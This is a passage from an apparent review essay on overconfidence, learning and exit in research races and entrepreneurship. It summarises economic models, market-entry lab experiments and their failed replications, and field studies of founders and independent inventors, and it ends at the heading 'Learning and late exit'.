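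Awaya and Krishna's historical example is the fifth-generation computer, which was to use massively parallel hardware. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States, the Alvey team in Britain and the European ESPRIT programme took it up in the mid-1980s, and all had abandoned it by the early 1990s. Awaya and Krishna mention a similar case in television screens, where Sony publicly gave up on emission displays in 2009 and other firms soon followed.

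Neither case shows that the survivor's curse was at work. Everyone could see that the few fifth-generation machines the teams built did not sell. This would have discouraged all the teams at about the same time, even if none of them had learned anything from the others' exits.

If racers learn in this way, the selection of optimists is weaker. A race is less likely to shrink to one believer, because each exit lowers the beliefs of those who remain and may lead some of them to quit too. But learning does not make the racers well calibrated before anyone quits. Until the first exit, A and B were both more hopeful than their combined evidence warranted. The lack of exits so far should therefore not reassure an outsider.

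### When an exit says little about feasibility

A firm may quit because it has found something better to do. In *Exit game with private information* (2022), each of two competing firms knows what it would gain by leaving but not what its rival would gain. These gains are independent in the model, so a firm that sees its rival leave for a good outside offer learns nothing about a shared technical goal.

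Firms may also leave a race because they fear they have fallen behind. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a project with several stages, where a firm that completes a stage can announce it or keep it secret. Firms eventually worry more about being behind than about the first stage being unsolvable, and they leave sooner than a lone firm would. A firm that solves the first stage shortly before the usual exit date hides its success, hoping its rival will give up. A firm's exit is therefore weaker evidence that the project is infeasible, and its silence is weaker evidence that it hasn't solved the first stage.

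Racers may also fail to learn from an informative exit. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt in which people faced the same choice one after another, each with some private information. Most behaved rationally, but those who did not often relied mainly or entirely on their own information rather than on earlier participants' choices. A racer who behaves like this will stay when a rational survivor would leave, so selection would be nearly as strong as it is with differing priors.

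### The startup that wins because it knows less

Learning does not always drive out the more hopeful firm. In Awaya and Krishna's model, an established firm and a startup are equally good at research and have the same costs and prize, but the established firm has better evidence about feasibility. Suppose both start with a 50% prior, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time for the established firm and 70% for the startup. As in the five-firm example, each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year if the goal is feasible, and the exit threshold is 10%. If neither succeeds, they leave as follows.

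| Incumbent's evidence | Startup's evidence | Chance of feasibility on both | Incumbent leaves (year) | Startup leaves (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Good | Bad | 63% | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Bad | Good | 37% | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 10% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

An incumbent with bad evidence leaves after 4.1 years, before it can learn whether the startup's evidence is good. To learn that, it would have to wait until year 13.7, when a startup with bad evidence would quit. By then so many attempts would have failed that even good evidence from the startup would not justify continuing. The startup learns whether the incumbent's evidence is good after 4.1 years, by seeing whether the incumbent leaves.

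When the incumbent has bad evidence and the startup has good evidence, the startup's belief that the goal is feasible falls from 51% to 21% when the incumbent leaves. This is still above the threshold, so the startup continues alone for more than eight years. In this case, if the goal is feasible, the startup has a 53% chance of winning and the incumbent 28%. Across all four combinations of evidence, the startup's advantage is smaller, 48% against 44%.

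Selection has left the more optimistic firm, the startup, in the race. Its 21% is exactly what the two firms' evidence implies, although it may look overconfident. The incumbent would agree with the 21% if it could see the startup's evidence.

Fallible judgment can also make entrants look optimistic. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* shows that people who start businesses will be more confident as a group than those who do not, even if everyone is underconfident. In that model, successful entrants are less confident than those who fail. In the five-firm race, by contrast, the more confident firms won more often, but only because they stayed longer.

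The startup has an advantage only if it can see the incumbent leave. If exits are invisible, Awaya and Krishna find that the better-informed firm earns more. When exits are visible and the gap in information is large, the only equilibrium is one in which the startup does better. When the gap is small, there can be another in which the roles are reversed. Even in the equilibrium that favors the startup, each firm earns more if its own evidence improves, so ignorance is not an advantage in itself. An incumbent would lose by replacing its experienced researchers with new PhDs who had no idea whether the goal was feasible.

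In the model, the two firms also do more research than would maximise their joint profit. When both have bad evidence, their combined evidence puts the chance of feasibility at 9.7%, just below the threshold. A merged company would never start, but the two rivals each spend four years on the project before giving up. This extra research makes success more likely overall, so the public may still gain from it.

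### Mistaken persistence

Unlike the startup, the searchers in the model by Howes and colleagues have no good reason to persist, because each believes that her project has an upward drift when none of the projects does. Each also knows that the others believe the same about their own projects, and thinks they are wrong. This is close to a case of differing priors. The projects are also independent, so no searcher can learn anything from another's exit.

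The table below applies their formulas to searchers who do not care about rank, with volatility and the cost of search both set to 1.

| Imagined drift | Average discovery | Average cost of search | Average net gain | Gain to others per $1 of discovery that makes this much search ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | $0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 | $1.01 |

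The average discovery improves with optimism, but the cost of search grows with the square of its value. At an imagined drift of 0.8, a searcher finds something twice as good as a sober searcher would, but spends everything she gains from it on the search. Whether society benefits depends on how much of a discovery's value goes to other people. If others gain 39 cents for every dollar the discoverer gains, an imagined drift of 0.5 leads to the best amount of search for society.

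Howes and colleagues describe overconfidence as a private subsidy to persistence. An actual subsidy could also prolong search, without requiring false beliefs. Paying 28% of an unbiased searcher's costs would make her search as long as one who wrongly believes the drift is 0.5.

Optimism also makes results more unequal. When the imagined drift rises from 0 to 0.5, the median discovery improves by 0.13 and the discovery at the 90th percentile by 0.44. Howes and colleagues prove more generally that optimism raises the variance of discoveries.

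They compare this prediction with data from 46 countries. A difference of one standard deviation in the share of entrepreneurs goes with a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Controlling for income per head and population reduces the sample to 34 countries and the figure to about 0.47. The ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles gives a similar but weaker result.

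When racers in the model do not care about rank, greater optimism multiplies every discovery by the same factor. This raises the variance but leaves the Gini coefficient and the percentile ratio unchanged, so a correlation with those two measures does not directly test the model's result about variance. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people in unequal countries may start businesses because they cannot find good jobs.

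The evidence about beliefs is somewhat stronger. Howes and colleagues look at whether people are confident they can start a business, whether others think them innovative, whether they consider entrepreneurship a good career and whether they know a recent founder. Each of the four is related to entrepreneurship on its own, but when all are considered together, only confidence remains related to it. Fear of failure and the actual rate of business failure have no clear relationship with entrepreneurship. Countries where people buy more lottery tickets have, if anything, fewer entrepreneurs.

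These results count against a simple taste for gambling as the explanation, but they do not show that entrepreneurs are deluded, since someone who says she can start a business may be right. The model also assumes a fixed population of searchers and predicts that optimists persist longer, whereas the data measure the number of entrepreneurs. Longer searches would raise that number at any one time, but so would easier entry.

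Mistaken persistence is also riskier in a race of disputed feasibility than in this model, where a searcher always keeps the best thing she has found. Suppose a lone firm in the five-firm example continues for another ten years after its belief reaches the 10% threshold. If interest is ignored, it expects to spend $9.6 billion for an expected prize of $6.3 billion. The public can expect a net gain if the breakthrough is worth at least 1.5 times as much to everyone as to the winner. If the evidence warrants a belief of only 1%, that multiple must be about 16.

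Overconfident people can also help others by revealing what they know. In Bernardo and Welch's *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001), once a few people have made the same choice, it is rational for the next person to copy them whatever her own information suggests, so later people learn nothing from her choice. An overconfident entrepreneur acts on her own information, so others can infer it from her choice.

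*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) illustrates the mechanism with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Suppose each person's private signal is right 70% of the time. If the second person's signal conflicts with the first person's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and a rational person might as well toss a coin. A slightly overconfident person follows her own signal instead. Because the others know she does this, the third person can infer both earlier signals, which raises his chance of choosing correctly from 74% to 78%. The second person's own chance is 70% either way.

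Greater overconfidence does lead people to make more mistakes. Suppose the first two people both had favourable signals and the third has an unfavourable one. He would be right 70% of the time if he followed the others, but only 30% of the time if he followed his own signal. Bernardo and Welch find that entrepreneurs fail more often than people who follow the herd, and that the best proportion of entrepreneurs balances these failures against the information they provide. That balance depends partly on group size and on how overconfident the entrepreneurs are.

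In a research race, a firm that ignores its rivals' exits can keep pursuing a feasible goal after a few misleading pilot studies have led everyone else to quit. If the firm fails, others benefit only if they find out, and the secrecy that firms use to protect their inventions would hide much of that evidence.

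## Laboratory experiments on overconfidence and market entry

Laboratory experiments can test parts of these models directly. The best-known, reported in Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), concerns one of the four reasons for entering a race, the belief that one's own team is better than the others. It tested whether people enter a contest more readily when skill rather than luck decides the winners.

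### The entry game

Between 12 and 16 people play together. In each round they learn the market's capacity, c (2, 4, 6 or 8), and all decide at the same time whether to enter. Anyone who stays out keeps a $10 stake. The c highest-ranked entrants share $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant loses the $10. With a capacity of 4, the top four win $20, $15, $10 and $5.

If E people enter, and E is at least c, their total profit is

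50 − 10(E − c).

The entrants as a group therefore break even when five more people enter than the market can hold. If more than that enter, the average entrant loses money.

Ranks are random in 12 of the 24 rounds and depend on performance on a set of puzzles or a quiz in the other 12. People take this test after making all 24 decisions, and nobody learns their rank until the end. The same people play both kinds of round, so someone who likes to gamble should enter more often in both. Extra entry in the skill rounds suggests that people expect to outrank the others.

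Too many people might also enter because they underestimate how many others will. To test this, Camerer and Lovallo asked every player to forecast the number of entrants and paid for correct forecasts. Suppose a player expects ten entrants when the capacity is four. She then expects the entrants to lose $10 in total, an average of $1 each. If she enters anyway, she probably thinks she is better than average. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that overconfidence about skill, rather than poor forecasting, caused most of the excess entry.

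They also varied how they recruited people. Half the sessions used a general invitation. For the other half, the invitation explained that earnings would depend on skill, so people who thought they were good at trivia had more reason to come. Each of these volunteers should have realised that the others had the same reason to come. Suppose a student knows more about sport than 80% of her university. If only the more knowledgeable half volunteers, she is ahead of only 60% of the volunteers. If she still bets as if she were ahead of 80%, she shows reference group neglect, which means she fails to allow for her competitors also having chosen to enter because they think they are good.

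Ordinary overconfidence should lower profits in the skill rounds of every session, and reference group neglect should lower them further among the volunteers. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, report the original results alongside those of their own two experiments. The table below divides profits from their second experiment, which paid in Czech crowns, by ten to put them on the same scale as the others.

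| Average total profit per round | Camerer and Lovallo | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General invitation, random ranks | $19.79 | $25.21 | 26.0 |
| General invitation, skill ranks | $10.83 | $23.75 | 21.0 |
| Volunteers, random ranks | $13.96 | $33.33 | 21.0 |
| Volunteers, skill ranks | −$13.13 | $28.54 | 20.4 |

In Camerer and Lovallo's general sessions, betting on skill lowered total profit by about $9, equivalent to roughly one extra entrant per round. Among the volunteers, it lowered profit by $27, equivalent to nearly three extra entrants, and the group lost money.

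The same mistake is possible in a race for a breakthrough. If five laboratories each put their chance of being first at 40%, those chances add up to 200%. An outsider can tell before the race ends that some of the estimates are too high, even without a view on whether the breakthrough is feasible.

### Replications with men and women

Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions, including all those with volunteers, had only male participants. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with both sexes in every session. Their first experiment, with 59 men and 59 women at a university in New Zealand, followed the original closely, but it used mazes instead of the puzzles and people played on computers.

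Their second experiment, with 56 men and 56 women in the Czech city of Brno, replaced the mazes and the sports quiz with addition problems, on which earlier research had found no difference between the sexes. Every session had seven men and seven women, and the instructions stated how many people were playing.

Neither replication reproduced the main finding. In the original, skill ranks lowered average profit by about $18 across all sessions. In the replications, the drop was about $3 on the same scale, and neither result was statistically significant. The test statistics imply standard errors of a little over $2, which makes a true effect near $18 very unlikely. However, the tests treat rounds as independent even though the same people played all of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

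The small remaining effect also depends heavily on individual sessions. In each experiment, one session out of eight accounts for more than half of the drop in profit.

Danková and Servátka (2018) called the result a partial replication in the first version of the paper, which covers only the New Zealand experiment, but the 2019 version calls it a failure to replicate. The result is ambiguous partly because participants in the first two sessions faced the capacities in different orders, so the rounds do not match up. Without those two sessions, the drop is about $4 and is closer to significance (p = 0.08).

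Unlike in the original experiment, volunteering did not increase entry, and in New Zealand it reduced entry. The next table gives the share of decisions in which people entered, with both kinds of round combined.

| | Women, general invitation | Women, volunteers | Men, general invitation | Men, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 43% | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| Experiment 2 | 52% | 51% | 51% | 56% |

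Danková and Servátka attribute the fall among women in New Zealand to good judgment. Men who volunteered scored higher on the sports quiz than women who volunteered, and the women seem to have anticipated this. But this explanation is incomplete, because in their regression, female volunteers also entered less when ranks were random and knowledge of sport was no help. There were only 29 women in the volunteer sessions and 30 in the others, so the finding may partly reflect who happened to come.

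Gender does not convincingly explain the failure to replicate either. If only men were overconfident, only the men in the new experiments should have entered more often when skill counted. Neither experiment found such a difference. Men who volunteered entered slightly more often than other men, but the difference was not significant in either experiment. Danková and Servátka mention other possible reasons, including the country, the two decades between the studies, the recruitment procedure and the presence of business students in two of the original sessions.

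A further problem is that volunteers in the new experiments scored no higher on the quizzes than people who had answered the general invitation. If volunteers are no better than anyone else, a player makes no mistake by ignoring that her rivals volunteered. Camerer and Lovallo did not report how their participants performed, so it is unclear whether their volunteers faced stronger competition.

The new experiments agreed with the original on one point, that people forecast the number of entrants well. In New Zealand they expected 6.2 entrants on average in the skill rounds, and 6.3 entered. In Brno they expected 7.3, and 7.5 entered. If people misjudge competition, they are more likely to misjudge how good their competitors are than how many there will be.

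### Easy and hard tasks

The difficulty of the task may matter more than the sex of the players. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company but decided against it, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid little attention to how strong the competition was. People feel more competent at easy tasks, so too many enter when the task is easy and too few when it is hard, even though their rivals face the same difficulty.

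Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, ran an experiment with 160 people who each took an easy quiz and a hard one. In groups of 40, they then chose which of the two quizzes to compete on. Each contest had one cash prize, $90 in one and $45 in the other. A lottery decided the winner, and people who ranked higher among those who chose the same contest got more tickets.

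When the easy quiz had the larger prize, 70% of people chose it, and 64% still chose it when its prize was smaller. If they had cared only about their expected winnings, about two thirds would have chosen whichever quiz had the larger prize. They chose the easy quiz even though they expected it to be more crowded. As a result, competitors had expected winnings of $5.09 on the hard quiz and $2.52 on the easy one.

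A second experiment, also with 160 people, added the option of giving up both contests for a 10% chance of $15. Of the participants, 64% chose the easy quiz, 21% chose the hard quiz, and 15% chose neither. Half estimated everyone's scores before choosing a contest and half afterwards. The order made no real difference, so people did not crowd into the easy contest merely because they forgot to consider their rivals.

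The people who chose the hard quiz most closely resemble entrants in a race for a difficult breakthrough. The table shows how everyone did on that quiz in the second experiment and how they thought they had done.

| Average score on the hard quiz, out of 10 | Actual score | Own estimate | Estimate of others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competed on the easy quiz | 1.87 | 3.93 | 4.42 |
| Competed on the hard quiz | 2.30 | 5.32 | 5.08 |
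| Competed on neither | 1.21 | 3.37 | 4.61 |

As Moore and Healy found for difficult tasks, most people overestimated their own score but underestimated their standing relative to others. Those who competed on the hard quiz thought they had beaten the average by about 0.2 points, but they had beaten it by about 0.4 (the average for all 160 people was 1.86). However, they overestimated their own scores by 3 points, while everyone else did so by about 2. The first experiment shows the same pattern, as competitors thought they led by 0.5 points and actually led by 0.6.

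These entrants were therefore right to think they were better than most people, but they greatly overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Being better than the average participant gave them only limited help, because they competed only with each other.

Cain and colleagues argue that beliefs about relative standing, rather than absolute performance, drive entry. In their second experiment, only beliefs about relative standing predicted which contest people entered. The difference between the two predictors was smaller in the first experiment. Cain and colleagues also cite Bolger, Pulford and Colman's *Market entry decisions* (2008), in which 96 people played 24 rounds of a partly skill-based game, as suggesting that entrepreneurs overestimate their absolute performance.

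If a breakthrough that most people consider very hard is like the hard quiz, too few people will try for it, because many capable people will assume that others are better placed. Those who do enter may face less competition than they should. They will tend to be better than average, and may judge their standing fairly well. They are more likely to misjudge how much they can achieve, and so how soon anyone will succeed.

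However, people who disagree about feasibility may also disagree about how hard the task is. An optimist may enter because she thinks the breakthrough is easier than others suppose. If this belief affects her as an easy quiz would, she may overrate her standing as well as her progress. The race would then attract people who are as confident as if the task were easy, even though most outsiders consider it hard. The experiments do not test this, because everyone took the same quizzes and could see how hard the questions were.

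### Whether entrants need be biased at all

Hogarth and Karelaia argue in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* that errors of judgment can cause excess entry even if people are not biased. Suppose 30 people out of 100 have the skill to succeed in a market, and 30 people enter because they believe they have it, but only 18 of them are right. The number who expect to succeed is correct, so the group is not overconfident overall, yet 40% of the entrants fail. Another 12 people would have succeeded but stay out, so their errors go unnoticed.

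Now suppose everyone becomes more timid, and half of those who would have entered stay out. Nine capable people and six others enter. The group is now underconfident, but 40% of entrants still fail. In simulations where skill and people's estimates of it vary continuously, Hogarth and Karelaia also find that some entrants fail even when people underrate their skill on average.

In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, training people to judge their skill better reduces both failures and missed opportunities, whereas making them less confident reduces failures but increases missed opportunities. They therefore think that telling entrepreneurs they are overconfident could do harm.

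They also object to Camerer and Lovallo's comparison between skill and random rounds. When few places are available and people don't know their own chances, it may be sensible for most of them to stay out. Once people have some idea of their skill, those with encouraging evidence have a reason to enter. More entry in the skill rounds is then a sensible response to information and does not show overconfidence.

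This objection explains a gap between the two kinds of round better than it explains a loss. If entrants judge their chances correctly given what they know, some will lose, but they should not lose money on average. Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers lost about $13 per round in total when skill counted, so unbiased errors of judgment do not easily explain their behaviour. But this loss comes from only four sessions with at most 64 people. In both replications, entrants made sizeable profits in the skill rounds, which suggests that, if anything, too few people entered.

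Benoît and Dubra (2011), whom Awaya and Krishna cite, raise a second objection, to experiments that ask people whether they are better than the median. Suppose 100 people are about to take a test and have no idea how they compare with each other. First they try a practice question. Everyone in the better half gets it right, and so do 60% of the worse half. That makes 80 people, of whom 50 are in the better half, so each of the 80 can correctly put her chance of being there at 62.5%. If the experimenter lets them choose between a bonus for finishing in the top half and the same bonus for winning a coin toss, all 80 should choose the test. 80% of people would then appear to think they are above the median, even though everyone has judged their chances correctly.

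A hard practice question produces the opposite result. If only 40% of the better half get it right, and none of the worse half do, 80 of the 100 people get it wrong. Each of them has a 37.5% chance of being in the better half and should prefer the coin toss, so the group looks underconfident. The contrast between easy and hard tasks can therefore arise without bias.

In a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini, participants saw two sample questions from a vocabulary test, then voted on whether the test or a die roll should decide who received a bonus. Most voted for the test in three of the four conditions and for the die roll in the fourth, where the test was hard and the bonus was real money.

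Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online, but unlike in the original, nearly three quarters of participants chose the test. The original die rolls could produce any number of winners, so he also tried a lottery with a fixed number, but this made no difference. Participants' votes depended partly on how they had done on the sample questions, as one would expect from Benoît and Dubra's argument. Risk attitudes played no significant role.

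Asking people for exact odds can help distinguish real overconfidence from apparent overconfidence. In both practice-question examples, the 100 people's chances of being in the better half average exactly 50%. If their stated chances averaged 60%, at least some of them would have to be wrong. Protte notes that Merkle and Weber (2011) and Benoît and colleagues (2014) later observed behaviour that looks overconfident even by Benoît and Dubra's stricter criteria. Benoît and Dubra's objection therefore weakens much of the older evidence but does not show that overconfidence is an illusion.

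People may also prefer to bet on themselves whatever they think of their chances. Some of Protte's participants who voted for the test said they wanted control over the outcome. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* describes an experiment that separated confidence from attitude to ambiguity (unknown odds). Overconfidence increased entry when skill decided the outcome but not when chance did. People also sought out ambiguity when it concerned their own skill, and this increased entry regardless of how confident they were. This preference may explain some of the entry that earlier researchers attributed to overconfidence.

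In *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, Chwolka and Raith (2023) consider the past evidence inconclusive and describe the effect of overconfidence on entry as ambiguous and perhaps irrelevant. The experiments do give some support for an effect in contests of skill, but its size seems to vary considerably with the task and the participants.

### Games that somebody always wins

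In all these games, everyone knows that the prize exists. A player may doubt that she will finish in the top four, but she knows that four places are available. The experiments therefore concern overplacement and provide little evidence about feasibility beliefs.

The games also leave out most of what happens during a race. Camerer and Lovallo's players received no information about their rank between rounds, so they could not learn from failure. The games therefore could not show whether setbacks drive out doubters first, or whether those who remain take the doubters' departure into account. In the New Zealand replication, a session took about 50 minutes, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's earnings. An unsuccessful entrant lost $10 that the experimenters had given her. People may judge their chances differently when they are risking their savings or several years of their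 career.

Selection is probably weaker in the laboratory too. An email about a sports quiz may attract a few more people who know about sport, but it did not raise the average score in the replications. A scientist who joins a race for a breakthrough has usually spent years choosing her field, employer and colleagues, and at each stage people with different beliefs could have gone elsewhere. A weak effect among student volunteers therefore does not rule out a strong one among scientists.

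An experiment could come closer to a race of disputed feasibility by using mazes that may have no exit. Participants would receive different evidence about whether an exit exists, estimate the odds that it does, and then pay for each minute they search. The experimenter could test whether more hopeful participants enter first and quit last, and could compare the estimates of those still searching with the odds supported by everyone's combined evidence. If participants could also see when others quit, the experiment would show whether those still searching learn from this as they rationally should. But the experiment would last only about an hour, and participants would have little reason to convince investors or themselves that an exit exists.

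## Field studies of founders and inventors: optimism, persistence and risk tolerance

Unlike student volunteers, founders risk their own savings and several years of work. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two thirds of them by starting a firm and most of the rest by buying one. Two thirds of the owners had invested at least $10,000, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. Cooper and colleagues asked the owners for the odds that their own business would succeed and the odds that any business like it would.

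| Stated odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 or better | 95% | 78% |
| 7 out of 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average, out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

Owners who were certain of success had different reasons. About 30% of them thought any business like theirs was certain to succeed, so they were confident about the type of business. Another third gave similar businesses even odds or worse, so they must have been confident about themselves. The same distinction applies in a race for a breakthrough, between a founder who thinks the goal is feasible and one who thinks her own team is exceptional.

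How wrong the owners were depends on what counts as failure. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 50% to 71% of firms closed or changed hands within five years, but an owner who sells a business has not necessarily failed. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* cites a 2003 study by Headd in which about half of firms closed within four years, and their owners considered about two thirds of those closures unsuccessful. If the failure rate is therefore about 33%, the owners' average odds of 81% were about 14 percentage points too high. If every closure or change of ownership counts as a failure, they were too high by 30 points or more.

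The gap between owners' odds for themselves and for similar businesses is harder to justify, since the average owner cannot be better than average. Some of the gap could be legitimate, because the typical owner had already been in business for a year and the survey missed firms that closed in their first few months. But owners who had just started were as optimistic as those in business for 16 months or more.

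Better-prepared owners were hardly more confident than the others. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics that earlier researchers had linked to success, such as a college education, previous business ownership and more starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success owners gave themselves, so an outsider could learn little about an owner's preparation from her confidence. However, people with little money or experience may start a business only if they have some other reason for hope, such as an excellent location. This would weaken the link between preparation and confidence among owners, even if everyone judged their chances sensibly.

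The survey also cannot show that optimism led people to start businesses. People tend to rate an option more highly after they have chosen it, and Cooper and colleagues cite research showing this for jobs, political candidates and bets on horses. An owner who gave herself a 60% chance of success before signing the lease might say 90% a year later. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* adds that such surveys leave out everyone who considered starting a business but decided against it.

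### Optimism before entry

Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship* (2014), avoided this problem with a survey that followed the same British households every year from 1991. Each year people said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and the next year they reported how things had turned out. Someone who repeatedly expects to do better than they actually do is an optimist in the sense of making an error, which is narrower than the sense used for racers with a high feasibility belief.

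Dawson and colleagues found that employees who later became self-employed were already about 10% more likely to predict an improvement than similar employees with the same prospects who never became self-employed. Among people established in self-employment, the figure was 38%. It fell when people left self-employment, and those who had returned to ordinary jobs were about as optimistic as employees who would later become self-employed.

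Only about a quarter of the difference in optimism between the established self-employed and other people existed before entry. Some of the increase after entry may be rationalisation, and running a new business also gives people more room for wishful thinking than a salaried job does. Early exits may also have contributed, because Dawson and colleagues counted people as established only if they had been self-employed for more than a year and would remain so for at least another year. If less hopeful founders quit early, those who remained would be more optimistic on average even if nobody's outlook had changed.

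Future founders could also look optimistic without being biased. Suppose half of all employees will earn £100 a day and half £50, but nobody knows in advance who will earn which, and anyone could earn £60 a day by working for themselves. Everyone first takes a job and forecasts the average, £75. Those who turn out to earn £50 then leave to work for themselves. Every future founder therefore overestimated their pay as an employee, even though £75 was an unbiased forecast given what they knew.

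Dawson and colleagues ruled out bad luck as the whole explanation. Bad luck alone would have worsened future founders' results without raising their forecasts, which were higher than other people's. Employees who said they wanted to start a business in the coming year were also more optimistic than those who did not, and they said this before their financial outcomes were known.

*Curb Your Enthusiasm* (De Meza, Dawson and colleagues, 2019) used the same survey to compare 618 employees who later became self-employed business owners with 7,367 who did not. The next table scores expected and actual changes as 1 for an improvement, 0 for no change and −1 for a deterioration.

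| Average score while still employees | Future business owners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the coming year | 0.324 | 0.287 |
| Result a year later | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Forecast minus result | 0.169 | 0.127 |

Both groups overestimated, but future owners did so by about a third more than the others. Nearly all of that difference came from their higher forecasts.

After adjusting for age, family circumstances and other factors, de Meza and colleagues estimated the difference in optimism at 0.125 standard deviations, which is small. If optimism is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen future owner would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen non-owner just under 54% of the time. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because four or five years of answers on a three-point scale are a noisy measure of temperament.

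Even so, an employee one standard deviation more optimistic than average was about a fifth more likely to become a business owner. *Over-optimism and entry and exit from self-employment* (2013), by two of the same researchers, Dawson and Henley, had already linked over-optimism to starting a business in Britain. A study by Puri and Robinson, cited in Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship*, found American entrepreneurs more optimistic than people of similar wealth, education and background.

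### What optimists earn

De Meza and colleagues found that business owners with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism, after controlling for what each had earned as an employee. A one-standard-deviation increase in optimism was associated with a drop of £283 a month, about a fifth of the average owner's earnings. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to more than £550.

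Among people who stayed in ordinary jobs, optimists went on to earn £48 a month more for each standard deviation of optimism. De Meza and colleagues attribute this to luck. An employee who misses out on a bonus one year will look like an optimist for having expected it, and her pay will probably recover. Future owners sometimes have bad luck too, which should make optimistic owners' later earnings look better than they otherwise would, so the true penalty for optimism may be larger than £283.

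De Meza and colleagues think optimists earn less because they start businesses that a more realistic person would not. Suppose an employee earns £2,000 a month and could earn £1,700 from running a café. If she overestimates the café's profits by £500, she will expect to earn £2,200 and will leave her job to open it. A realist with the same salary would open a café only if it were likely to earn more than £2,000, so the realists who open cafés earn more on average.

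Optimists might instead run their businesses badly, for example by ordering too much stock. De Meza and colleagues argue that in that case both pessimists and optimists should earn less than realists. They found no sign of this pattern, and earnings fell as optimism rose. But with only 618 future owners, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

De Meza and colleagues also found that smokers and married people who later divorced were too optimistic about their finances. They take this as evidence that their measure reflects a general disposition, although they did not control for other personality traits.

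Low earnings alone do not show that founders made a mistake. De Meza and colleagues cite research by Hurst and Pugsley, in which the most common reason people gave for starting a business was wanting to be their own boss. A founder who values independence may knowingly accept less money. But she would then forecast the lower income correctly, so this preference cannot explain why future owners' forecasts were too high.

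### Inventors who ignored advice to stop

Independent inventors resemble racers for a breakthrough more than shopkeepers do, because an inventor often doesn't know whether the idea can work or whether anyone will want it. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza studied inventors who had asked independent evaluators to assess their inventions and were advised to stop. They describe this advice as a very good guide to whether an invention would fail. Even so, 29% of the inventors kept spending money on their projects and 51% kept spending time.

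The difference between the two figures is consistent with the exit threshold, which is lower when research requires less time and money. An inventor who tinkers at weekends gives up little, so even a small chance of success may justify the work, while paying for another prototype requires more confidence.

Optimism was strongly related to persistence. Among inventors advised to stop, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Inventors as a group were also more optimistic and overconfident than the general population.

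But overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference to whether inventors persisted. This is surprising, because someone too sure of her own estimate should pay less attention to an evaluator's. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza's thesis on inventors who had consulted a Canadian evaluation agency, found the same pattern. Optimism and the illusion of control (an exaggerated belief in one's influence over events) affected their decisions, while overconfidence had no significant effect.

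One possible explanation is that optimism and overprecision are separate traits. Hilton (2011) gave people two sets of general-knowledge questions at different times and found that those who were too sure of their answers on one set tended to be too sure on the other. This tendency had no detectable relationship with their optimism. The inventor study also measured overconfidence with general-knowledge questions, and an inventor who isn't overconfident about general knowledge may still be overconfident about her invention.

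Inventors who had spent more before the evaluation also tended to spend more after it. Those who had spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Past spending should not affect the exit threshold, because quitting will not recover it, and Åstebro and colleagues interpret the result as a sunk-cost bias. However, an engine costs more to develop than a bottle opener, both before and after an evaluation, so differences in project cost could produce the same pattern without any bias. Adomdza found that inventors who had spent longer on their inventions discounted the advice more. This could also be a sunk-cost effect, but some of those inventors may have learned things that the evaluators didn't know.

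Dawson and colleagues point out a weakness in the link with optimism. Inventors may become optimistic after committing themselves to a project, and researchers did not compare the inventors' forecasts with results. An inventor who has spent $5,000 against expert advice has a reason to describe herself as hopeful in a survey.

In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) calculated what a sample of 1,091 inventions had earned. Only 75 reached the market, and 60% of those lost money, so about 30, under 3% of the sample, made a profit. Six of them had annual returns above 1,400%.

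Because of these few successes, someone who had invested in all 1,091 inventions would have earned 11.4% a year before tax. This is more than the return on safe assets but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds. An inventor with only one invention cannot spread her money this way, and will most likely lose whatever she spends on it. Her persistence may still be reasonable from society's point of view, since society shares in all the successes, and Åstebro's figures leave out whatever customers and later inventors gained.

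### Learning and late exit

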